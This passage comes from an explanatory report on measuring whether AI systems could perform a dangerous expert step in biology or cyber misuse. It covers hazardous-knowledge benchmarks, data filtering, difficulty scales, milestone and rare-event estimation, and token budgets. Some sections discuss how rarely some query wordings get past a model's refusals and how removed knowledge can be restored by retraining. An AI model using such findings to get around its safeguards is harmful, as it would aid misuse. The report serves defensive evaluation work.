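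The general score explained 71% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks behind it, implying a typical correlation of about 0.84 with each. Hazardous knowledge was therefore about as closely tied to general capability as ordinary exam subjects. It also rose with the computing used in training, with a correlation of 0.91 for biology. In a newer analysis, Ai2 also concluded that results on WMDP depend more on general reasoning than on safety.

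This may apply to a specialist's practical judgment as well as to facts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test to measure this kind of practical knowledge. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, exam-style tests miss the troubleshooting that laboratory work depends on, much of which people learn from colleagues instead of textbooks.

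General-purpose systems did well on the Virology Capabilities Test. TIME reported that virologists with doctorates scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 systems released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the test's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period.

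*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) provides similar evidence. It compares systems on two tests of finding errors in biology protocols and answering questions about them. Systems with better general and biology scores made fewer mistakes. The comparison combines the two kinds of score, so it doesn't show how well general ability alone would have predicted the results.

The simplest explanation is that systems learn specialised knowledge from the same broad training that improves everything else. Their skill at practical virology has improved a lot along with their general ability since 2022, even though the field is specialised. The same could be true of the expert step, so the staff would be unwise to assume that a system is weak at it just because it is specialised.

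The pattern is less consistent among systems of similar strength. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's system Beam with 12 others on six biology tests. All 13 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best score | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 8 |
| Advanced biology research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 8 |
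| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% | 3 (tied) |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% | 1 |
| First agentic task | – | 82.1% | 100% | 11 |
| Second agentic task | – | 27.9% | 46.2% | 11 |

All six tests are about biology, but Beam came first on one knowledge test and eleventh on both agentic tasks, in which systems carry out several steps with software tools. Kimi K3, which led on the two broadest tests, scored slightly below Beam on virology.

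Chance probably explains some of these differences. On the pathogen test, one percentage point separated the top five systems, and each agentic task had only ten cases. The ranking also depends on the scoring. On the second agentic task, Beam rose to fifth when Reflection AI counted each system's best result from three attempts. Even so, the uneven results are what one would expect if specific skills matter more once systems have similar general abilities. They also suggest that a good score on biology questions is a poor guide to multi-step biology work.

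### What can break the correlation

The correlation holds as long as developers build new systems in much the same way as old ones. They can break it by removing a subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a small language model (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch. For some versions, they first removed text related to biological threats. The next table compares the unfiltered version with one of the filtered ones.

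| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge related to threats | 43.6% | 33.9% |
| MMLU, a broad academic exam | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| LAMBADA, text comprehension | 51.9% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 55.2% | 55.8% |

The four general scores fell slightly or rose, but the threat-related score fell by almost ten points. After correction for guessing among four options, the share of questions that the system could answer fell from 25% to 12% on the threat-related test and from 28% to 26% on MMLU. The threat-related test had 868 questions after the researchers removed those that other systems could answer from the options alone. With that many questions, a drop this large is very unlikely to be chance.

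Someone who knew only the filtered system's general scores would have predicted that it would score about 43% on the threat-related questions, as a nearly identical system did. The filtered systems also resisted relearning the subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on related text. These systems are far weaker than current leading ones, and multiple-choice questions measure knowledge better than practical skill. But the experiment shows that a developer can reduce a system's knowledge of one subject without changing its general ability much.

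Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained system's processing of chosen topics. It lowered the threat-related scores by similar amounts, but the effect was much less durable because further training on unrelated text quickly reversed it. A low score after this kind of removal reflects how the system behaves as released, but a user who can retrain it might recover much of the missing knowledge.

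Training can also raise a particular skill. In the analysis by Hardy and colleagues, systems with instruction tuning, which trains a system to follow users' requests, were 1.8 units higher on the ability specific to following instructions and 0.2 units lower on general ability. They were also one unit lower on the ability specific to solving puzzles in stories, though that estimate varied more. Systems ten times larger were about one unit higher on general ability but almost the same on five of the six specific abilities.

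Developers' priorities may have similar effects. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's systems did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involved images, while some of Google's showed the opposite pattern. They consider this weak evidence of specialisation. In the protocol tests, reasoning versions of systems often did better than standard versions with similar general scores. None of these examples shows a developer training a system for a hazardous skill, but a company that trained its system heavily on laboratory troubleshooting could plausibly raise that skill well above what the system's general ability predicts.

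Tools can make up for knowledge that a system lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the systems each one with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered systems did well, even though they knew much less about the subject. A test without search tools could therefore badly underestimate what the same system can do with them. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right text could also read it themselves, so the system may add little.

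### What past systems imply about a new one

A correlation across past systems gives the staff a reasonable starting estimate if the new system resembles those systems in its training and tools. The estimate is probably too high if the developer filtered the relevant data, and probably too low if the developer trained the system specially for related work. The developer's staff can find out whether either happened. That information is more useful than a more precise correlation, which would not show how this particular system differs from the rest.

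The correlation is also uncertain. With only 26 systems, as in the study by Ren and colleagues, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.94. Across that interval, the top of the range around a 5% prediction in the invented example would vary from 17% to 42%. Systems from the same developer often share data and methods, so 26 systems provide less evidence than 26 unrelated ones would.

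The staff can narrow the range by testing the skill itself. Suppose they have 20 items that require the same skill as the expert step, and the system has a roughly even chance of getting each one right. Its results would reduce the standard deviation of the specific part from 0.87 to about 0.40 logits. If the prediction for the step was still 5%, the range would be about 2% to 10% instead of 1% to 23%. But this holds only if the items do require the same skill, and the staff would still need to know how difficult the step is.

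## Predicting difficulty from the content of a task

Hernández-Orallo (2026) points out in *Artificiality's First Exam* that an item-response model can't measure the difficulty of an item that no system has solved, let alone one that no system has tried, such as the expert step.

The alternative is to predict difficulty from the content of the task. If long calculations and graduate-level chemistry have made past items harder, they should make a new item harder too, even if no one has attempted it.

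### Difficulty as a weighted sum

Explanatory item-response models calculate each item's difficulty with a formula:

b = Σ(weight × feature) + error

A feature is something a rater can judge from the task, such as the number of reasoning steps or the level of education it requires. Its weight is the number of logits that one unit of the feature adds to the difficulty, and the error is the part of the difficulty that the features don't explain. The fitting program estimates the weights from items that systems have already attempted. METR's use of human time is a version of this model with one feature. The oldest such model, Fischer's linear logistic test model of 1973, has no error term, so in that model the features determine difficulty completely.

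Suppose the staff use two features, knowledge with a weight of 1 and reasoning with a weight of 0.5, and rate the expert step at 5 for knowledge and 4 for reasoning. The predicted difficulty is (1 × 5) + (0.5 × 4) = 7, which gives a system with an ability of 3 a 1.8% chance of success. If the error has a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the 95% range runs from about 0.1% to 27%. This range is wide, but still more informative than an ability score alone.

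The range assumes that the error on the expert step is typical of the errors on ordinary items. This may not hold if no item in the bank requires hands-on skill. That feature is then zero for every item, so any weight on it fits the results equally well, and the fitting program can't estimate how much difficulty hands-on skill adds. If the staff leave the feature out and hands-on skill does make the step harder, they will underestimate the step's difficulty and overestimate the system's chance of success.

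### Eighteen scales of demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 general scales, each measuring how much a written task demands of whoever attempts it. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The last two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which is based on how long a competent person would take. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong.

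Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", and its rubric describes every level with three examples. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. The levels are also meant to reflect how few people would succeed. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives the rule of thumb L = log_B(√B/p), where L is the level and p is the share of the world's population that would succeed. With B = 10, about one person in three could solve a level 1 item, and about one in 32,000 could solve a level 5 item.

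The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each scale, they gave it the rubric and an item and told it to reason step by step before choosing a level. This produced 289,944 ratings.

They then tested 15 AI systems on these items. To measure a system's ability on one scale, they kept only items that demanded at least as much on that scale as on any other, calculated the success rate at each level and fitted a logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the system has a 50% chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B's ability on the natural sciences knowledge scale was 4.3, based on 3,785 items. Repeating this for every scale gives each system a profile of 18 abilities.

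Each of these abilities depends only on one system's results, so it doesn't change when someone tests a new system, unlike the abilities in an item-response model. These abilities are also less sensitive than accuracy to the mix of items. If the evaluators included every level-5 natural-science item 500 times, Llama's accuracy would fall from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

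### Predictions on familiar and new benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each system to predict its success on single items from their 18 demand levels and unguessability. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which groups similar items and predicts the success rate of the training items in that group. For comparison, the researchers also fitted a linear model to the same 19 features, a forest to three of them, and a small language model to the text of the question.

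The table shows how often each method, given one success and one failure, assigned the higher probability to the success. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The averages give more weight to the stronger systems.

| Predictor | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 19 features | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| Linear model, 19 features | 80% | 78% | 71% |
| Forest, 3 features | 74% | 70% | 64% |
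| Language model reading the text | 84% | 79% | 69% |

The demand levels predicted success as well as the language model did on familiar benchmarks and better on new ones, so they apparently describe something that carries over from one test to another. The forest's probabilities were also fairly accurate, differing from actual success rates on new benchmarks by an average of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the language model.

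The results are weaker for the strongest system, OpenAI's o1, which solved 84% of the items. The forest's score for o1 fell from 85% on familiar benchmarks to 71% on new ones. The linear model, which is closest to the weighted sum in an explanatory item-response model, scored only 61%. The researchers attribute much of the drop to a shortage of very hard items. Today's leading systems are considerably stronger than o1.

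The three-feature forest, which used only atypicality, volume and unguessability, achieved more than half of the full forest's advantage over guessing on new benchmarks. It had no information about the knowledge or reasoning that an item required. Some of the predictive power therefore comes from how familiar, long or guessable the items are, and these features matter less for a step that has no answer options and appears in no test.

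An average error of 3.7 percentage points would be good enough for choosing a system for a routine job, but it is larger than the probability being estimated when a step has a 2% chance of success. The researchers calculated the error by sorting predictions into ten equal bands, the lowest of which covers 0% to 10%. Errors within a band can cancel, so the calculation can't show whether the forest distinguishes a 0.1% chance from a 5% one.

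### The top of the scales

The item set has 699 items at level 5 for knowledge of natural sciences, but level 5 has no upper limit. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses the same scales to study AI systems' propensities, describes 5+ as a demand above the rubric's highest example. Graduate exam questions can therefore share a level with problems that only a handful of people could solve. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the set contains very few high-quality items above level 5, and they found that the best systems still succeeded fairly often at the top level.

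This causes a different problem for each of their methods. A random forest can't predict a success rate lower than the lowest in its training data. If a system solved 40% of the level-5 items most like the expert step, the forest would predict about 40% for the step, even if the step belonged at level 8. The logistic curve keeps falling beyond level 5, but the researchers fitted it on the assumption that success reaches zero at level 20, and gave that assumption half of the total weight. For a system that succeeds more than half the time at level 5, the assumption partly determines both its estimated ability and its predicted success on harder tasks.

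The ratings are also least certain at the top. Five of the researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings by rating 50 items per scale themselves, with three people rating each item, then met to settle the larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. By the standard formula for this index, that means two ratings on a six-level scale typically differ by about 0.9 of a level. Under the rule of thumb, this is an eightfold difference in how many people could solve the item.

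Only three of the 50 items had to come from any given level, so there may be very little evidence for the top of some scales. The researchers also say that some disagreements arose because items were beyond the raters' expertise. The expert step would be beyond most raters too. A specialist could rate it more reliably, but would need to know how hard it is compared with thousands of items in other fields.

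Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for items that now get the top rating. By the same rule of thumb, about 25 people alive could solve an item at level 9 and two or three could solve one at level 10, so nobody could check such ratings against a survey. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* tries to calibrate the levels with items that people have attempted, using a language model to help adjust the results from the groups tested to the whole world. This should help with ordinary items, but there are hardly any results to adjust for a step that few people have ever attempted.

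### Tacit knowledge, physical work and slow feedback

The scales cover some parts of an expert step quite well. If the step includes a long calculation, or requires someone to diagnose a failure from written results, the ratings for reasoning and for recognising relevant information should give some indication of its difficulty. Another scale covers knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, which matters for anyone who has to notice a mistake.

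Tacit knowledge, such as the practical troubleshooting that virologists learn from colleagues, is harder to rate on the knowledge scales. Those scales are based on levels of education, but an experienced technician may have tacit knowledge that a professor lacks. Raters also see only the written task, which may not mention the skill. A single scale covers physics, chemistry, biology, astronomy and the earth sciences, so a system could have high ability on it and still lack the skill the step requires.

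The only scale relevant to physical work covers spatial relationships and predicting how objects will interact. All the items are text, and most are rated zero on this scale. No scale measures manual skill or slow feedback. Volume depends on how long a competent person would work in ideal conditions, excluding interruptions, so a month spent waiting for a result would presumably add nothing.

The researchers also ruled out tasks like these when they chose benchmarks. They required an objective answer that software could grade, and excluded tasks with long answers or several valid solutions. They then dropped 0.9% of the remaining items because GPT-4o gave no usable rating, sometimes because a moderation filter blocked the request. Losing these items hardly matters for a general item set, but a filter would be especially likely to block a description of a dangerous step.

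Another concern is how the demands combine. Zhou and colleagues tested a formula that turns the gap between ability and demand on each of 18 scales into a probability, then takes a kind of average of those probabilities and the chance of a lucky guess. The best version ranked about 76% of pairs correctly. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of meeting each of 17 demands but a 2% chance of meeting the last, and that guessing is impossible. The formula predicts a 67% chance of success, only ten points lower than if the last demand were as easy as the others. If the task really requires meeting all 18, as in the chain model, the chance can't be higher than 2%. A weighted sum of demands has the same weakness as a weighted sum of benchmark scores.

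The researchers encourage evaluators to add scales. Evaluators could write rubrics for manual skill and for delay in feedback. To estimate the weights, they would need results from AI systems on harmless tasks that vary in both. This would take considerable work, but it would be more useful to them than adding a higher top level to the existing scales.

### Puzzles built from their solutions

Hernández-Orallo's approach needs neither raters nor weights. His test, C-test ONE, consists of sequence puzzles. The examiner starts with a rule, uses it to generate a sequence, and shows the first part to an AI system, which has to continue it. Because the rule comes first, the examiner knows the right answer even if no system can find it.

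The difficulty of a puzzle is the length of the best hint, plus a term for the work of using it:

difficulty = smallest value of [bits(hint, given the terms shown) + log₂(tokens used)]

The calculation uses a reference system, usually the small open-weight Qwen3-14B. A hint's size in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the reference system assigns to its text, so an unsurprising hint adds few bits. Tokens are the pieces of text that the system produces while working out the continuation. The formula adapts a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Someone who tried hints in order of plausibility would need at most about 2^difficulty steps, so each extra bit of difficulty doubles that maximum.

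In one puzzle, the sequence rotates through Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. The 13 terms shown include all three ratings but only four of the five tastes. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B wrongly restarted the tastes after the fourth. With the hint "5 basic tastes", it got the sequence right using 1,184 tokens. The hint contributes 31.6 bits to the puzzle's difficulty and the tokens contribute 10.2, for a total of 41.8 bits. Without hints, twelve AI systems gave the right continuation in 14 of 36 attempts.

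Another AI system generated 151 puzzles. In 107 of them, the rule gave the same sequence every time. Of those, 71 had no rival rule of similar length that fitted the visible terms but continued differently. The certified items are the 51 of these that the reference system, Qwen3-14B, could continue correctly when given a suitable description or, for the easiest, without one. Because the reference system only has to follow the rule, not discover it, a weak system can help to set puzzles that much stronger ones can't solve.

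Across the certified items, the correlation between difficulty and the twelve systems' success was −0.79 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67). The table gives the average success rates.

| Difficulty in bits | Items | All twelve systems | Six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

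This is a strong correlation for a measure that uses no results from the systems being tested. However, counting the characters in the rule as first written does almost as well, with a correlation of −0.68. Bits have a clearer advantage on the harder half of the puzzles with the six strongest systems, where the correlation is −0.48 for bits and −0.31 for characters. The overall correlation for bits also varies with the reference system, and was −0.53 and −0.72 with two other small systems that each certified their own set of puzzles.

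The fitted curve for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest system tested, falls below a one-third chance of success at about 190 bits. The system solved two of the ten items above that point in most of its attempts. With so few items, the 95% interval for its true rate is 3% to 56%. All twelve systems failed every attempt at the same five of these ten items. Hernández-Orallo still assigns those five finite difficulties, between 192 and 303 bits, which he says item-response models can't do for items that no tested system has solved.

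It is less clear that those difficulties are right. Nobody can check the order of the five unsolved items until a system solves some of them. Systems answered the item with the highest difficulty, 380 bits, correctly once in 36 attempts, but never answered an item at 192 bits correctly.

The measure can also be too high, because the search for hints may miss a short one or the reference system may lack some common knowledge. Two items above 190 bits needed long descriptions that listed things like the chess pieces or the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest systems knew these lists and solved the two items in 61% and 78% of their attempts. Overestimating difficulty would be the more worrying error for the safety staff, since it would make a dangerous step look safer than it is. The measure can be too low as well, because a cryptographic rule can be short to state but practically impossible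 to infer from its output. No such rule passed certification, because the reference system couldn't compute one.

### From puzzles to an expert step

Measuring the expert step in bits would require writing down a solution and calculating how unlikely a reference system is to produce it when given the task. This might work for a part of the step that consists of finding an idea. A serious drawback is that the dangerous solution would have to be put in writing.

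The calculation fails for physical skills. The instructions for riding a bicycle are short, but following them takes practice. The formula includes only the logarithm of the work needed to follow a hint, so a thousand times more work adds just 10 bits. A reference system that produces text also can't carry out a physical procedure, so it couldn't certify the item. The search argument assumes that each guess can be checked quickly, as in a sequence puzzle. If every attempt takes weeks and uses up materials, even a 10-bit search, with about a thousand guesses, isn't feasible.

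Success on the puzzles is weak evidence of success on the step. Across the ten systems that also have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ability on the puzzles correlated at 0.87 with that score. The puzzles therefore seem to measure much the same general ability as ordinary benchmarks, and the staff already have a good estimate of that ability. Their subjects, which include cooking, farming and sport, give no reason to think the puzzles also measure a specialist's skill. Hernández-Orallo presents the test as a first demonstration, limited to sequences and mostly to Western culture, and suggests trying interactive tasks, such as small games, next.

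His way of building items is easier to transfer than his unit of difficulty. Evaluators who already know a solution can set and grade a task that they couldn't solve from scratch. CWE-bench uses a similar method, with weaknesses planted in real software. For a laboratory skill, specialists could introduce a known fault into a harmless procedure and ask an AI system to find it. They could vary the difficulty by making the fault more or less obvious, but they would need results from people or AI systems to measure how much the difficulty changed.

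## Measuring small success probabilities directly

Once specialists have built a harmless task that requires the same skill as the expert step, the safety staff can run the system on it and count the successes, without needing an ability score or an estimate of difficulty. But if the true chance of success is 2%, nearly all the runs will fail, and the staff have to determine which success rates those failures rule out.

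### What failures can rule out

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n failures in a row give 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Showing that p is below 1% takes about 300 failed runs, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. At $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the Zero Energy range, 300 runs would cost roughly $50,000 and 3,000 runs roughly $500,000.

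After 300 failures, the true rate could be 0.9% or zero, so the limit is not an estimate of it. A single success among the 300 runs would raise the limit only to about 1.6%, but it would prove that the system can do the task. Even a rate below 1% may be too high if the actor can retry many times.

Runs on one task reveal little about other tasks, even similar ones. Suppose a system either always passes or always fails each task, which is roughly the pattern Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. Then 300 failures on one task amount to a single observation, and the system might still solve up to 95% of tasks of that kind. Ten failed runs on each of 30 tasks would lower that limit to 9.5%. The staff can't test the expert step itself, only substitutes for it, so they should try many substitutes before running any one hundreds of times.

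### Estimating a task from its parts

Splitting a long task into stages can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Phuong and colleagues proposed this in 2024 for tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators define milestones and start the system at each one, with the earlier stages already completed by a human-written solution or a previous run that got that far. They measure the success rate for each stage and multiply the rates, as in the chain model.

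Suppose a task has four stages and the system has a 10% chance at each, so that one full run in 10,000 succeeds. With 100 runs of each stage, the typical error in the estimated success rate for the whole task would be about 60% of the true value. Reaching the same accuracy with full runs would take roughly 25,000 runs.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked such estimates on ten tasks easy enough for full runs to succeed fairly often. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and maths questions, and the researchers chose ones where each stage depended on the one before. They compared 100 full runs of each task with 100 runs per milestone, mostly using GPT-4o.

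The estimates were accurate when a full run counted as a success only if the system also gave the right answer at every milestone, in the right order. Under that rule, the success rate from full runs fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were consistently too low, and the success rate from full runs fell outside the interval for seven tasks.

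This happens because a system can reach the right final answer by another route. It may skip a milestone or complete the milestones in a different order, but the product of the stage rates covers only the planned route. Højmark and colleagues expect a larger bias in open-ended work such as debugging a large program, where there are many sensible places to start. The same is true of a misuse pathway if the actor cares only about the result.

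Phuong and colleagues used a second method for tasks that the system failed even with milestones. At each step, the system suggests several actions and a human expert picks the first one that looks useful. If the expert picks suggestion number i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is one half even when the expert accepts the first suggestion, so ten steps the system could have managed alone would give an estimate of one in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were far too low and had little relation to the true success rates.

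### Milestone estimates since 2024

Later work has found errors in the other direction. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, point out that a system usually starts each milestone from a clean state, but in a full run it has to build on its own earlier work. They cite a benchmark of 304 linked software bugs. Systems fixed an average of 58.9% of the bugs when the earlier ones had already been repaired correctly, but only 36.5% when they worked from their own earlier repairs. Nearly half of the later failures were on bugs that the same systems could fix from a clean start.

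*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar example. An early coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Simply multiplying the steps' success rates also ignores that systems can notice and repair their mistakes. In the paper's model of long runs, survival depends mainly on how often they do so.

Peng and colleagues recommend multiplying the stages' success rates before the full runs to predict success on the whole task, then reporting the natural logarithm of predicted over actual success. If four stages with 80% success each predict 41% for the whole task and the system manages 10%, the result is 1.4. A negative result means the system did better than predicted, perhaps because it recovered from errors or found another route. Evaluators could measure this gap on easier tasks and use it to correct estimates for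 harder ones, but they would have to assume that the gap stays the same. They couldn't check this on the hardest tasks, because full runs would almost never succeed.

Stage results can still show where a system fails. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang et al., 2026) describes a security exercise in which a system has to find a piece of information, complete several other actions and then use the information. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at using the information partly because, in many of the failed runs, it had never found it. It found the information in 95.4% of runs when given a hint about how to reach the right service, compared with 65.5% when given an uninformative message of the same length.

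With the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint had the opposite effect, and finding the information no longer reliably predicted success. A bottleneck in one system may therefore not be one in its successor. Shao and colleagues recommend separately reporting how often a system reaches the part of a task that tests the skill and how often it succeeds from there. A failed run that never reached the expert part of a task gives the staff no evidence about the expert skill.

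If the system fails every run at every milestone, the estimated product is zero, and only an upper limit is informative. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limit depends heavily on the consequences of a failure for the actor. It re-analyses a result from Phuong and colleagues in which two early Gemini systems failed all ten runs at each of four milestones.

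If every failure sends the actor back to the start, these results imply with 97.5% confidence that the total chance of success stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the actor keeps all earlier progress, this holds for only 10 attempts, because the actor needs four successes in total rather than four in a row. Over 50 attempts, the same forty failures would be compatible with a 0.3% chance of success if the actor has to start again after each failure, and 65% if the actor keeps earlier progress.

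These limits hold only if there are no alternative routes and the chance of success in real use, whatever has happened so far, is never higher than in the tests from prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests don't check these assumptions, and the findings of Højmark and colleagues are a reason to doubt them. A hidden factor that affects every stage, such as whether the system knows one crucial technique, would also make the calculation too optimistic.

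### Copying the most promising runs

Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing techniques that physicists and engineers use to estimate the probability of rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses one of these, adaptive multilevel splitting. This method also multiplies conditional probabilities, but it sets the intermediate levels from the samples as they come in, so nobody has to choose them in advance.

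*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts another technique. A language model writes many responses in parallel. At regular checkpoints, the algorithm copies the unfinished responses that seem most likely to lead to the rare event and drops some of the others. It gives each copy a smaller weight, so the estimate is correct on average.

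The researchers tested this on a very small language model that sometimes wrote toxic children's stories. For one story opening, they used about a million ordinary samples to estimate the chance of a toxic story at 1 in 80,000. Weighted ensemble sampling gave nearly the same figure from 14,336 samples when the researchers averaged 40 repetitions. Estimates from single repetitions varied by more than the probability itself, and even with good settings, the method was only about as precise as ordinary sampling with twice as many samples. The 1 in 80,000 figure is also uncertain, because a million samples at that rate would include only about 13 toxic stories.

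To apply this to an agent's task, evaluators would need to save and copy the system's whole working environment partway through a run, and they would need some sign of which runs are going well. They could do this with a simulated network, but it would be much harder with a laboratory procedure. Copying also doesn't help if the system can't do the task at all.

### Forecasting from the most successful queries

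A developer may also want to know whether any of a very large number of users will get a harmful answer, even if testing produced none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the elicitation probability for this, which is the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour each time someone sends it. A query that the system nearly always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand.

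Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these highest values grow predictably with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, then −ln Q(n) follows a power law, shrinking by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. This is based on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Hydrologists use it to forecast floods worse than any on record.

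In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. Between these two points, −ln Q falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold step, the best query in 10,000 should work about 5% of the time and the best in 100,000 about 13%.

The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest values in each test set. They tried it on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, including test sets of only 100 queries, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the misses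 must often have been large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

The method assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the system's replies, which would make the forecast too low.

This study forecasts the tail of a distribution over queries, for a behaviour the system can already produce. The system has the information but usually withholds it, so the forecast concerns how often some wording gets past the refusal. At a bottleneck step, the system may lack the skill. Then no wording will help, and if every query has an elicitation probability of zero, there is no line to fit. A malicious user needs the system to answer and the answer to be correct, and this method mainly covers the first.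 It could help with the second only if the system already succeeds occasionally at the expert task and its success depends on how the user describes the problem.

### More attempts

A system can solve more of a fixed set of tasks if it gets repeated attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, forecast the share of tasks that a system will solve at least once in k attempts. For a task with success probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The share for the whole set depends on how p varies between tasks. In this invented example, the average p is 10% in every row.

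| Chance of success per attempt | Solved in 1 attempt | In 100 | In 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Spread out, with most tasks near zero | 10% | 41% | 63% |
| 100% on a tenth of tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Kazdan and colleagues describe the spread with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. I used one for the middle row.

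They fit the curve to a small number of attempts and use most of those attempts on the hardest tasks, because the tasks with the lowest chances of success determine the results when k is large. Their forecasts were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods when checked against 10,000 attempts per task.

A beta distribution gives every task some chance of success, however small, so it can't represent a task that the system will never solve, and its forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Kazdan and colleagues state this assumption and another, that the system learns nothing from its failed attempts. For the expert step, the staff would be assuming that the system can eventually succeed, which is what they want to find out.

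### Larger computing budgets

A system can also use extra computing to work longer on a single attempt. Evaluators usually cap this with a token budget, a limit on how much text the system can read and write during a run. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 study by the AI Security Institute (AISI), found that about 8% of the tasks in the institute's suite of short cyber exercises were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million.

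A tight token cap lowers measured success most on the longest tasks, because the tokens a system needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. No system completed The Last Ones, the 32-step range, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped runs at 10 million could have recorded 300 failures and put the success rate below 1%. That estimate would have been correct for the 10-million budget but badly misleading about a user willing to pay for more. Extra runs at the same budget would have made the evaluator more confident in the estimate without showing what a larger budget could achieve.

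The token cap also changes estimates of ability. For the leading systems, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Newer systems gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

The benefit of more inference compute varies a lot between subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 systems on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task and condition. The table shows the average gain from using a much larger compute budget than usual.

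| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On the cyber exercises, all ten systems tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower limits on what the systems can do. A score that stops rising with more tokens is harder to interpret. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level, probably because it lacked the ability, while Claude Mythos Preview stopped improving after completing most of the steps.

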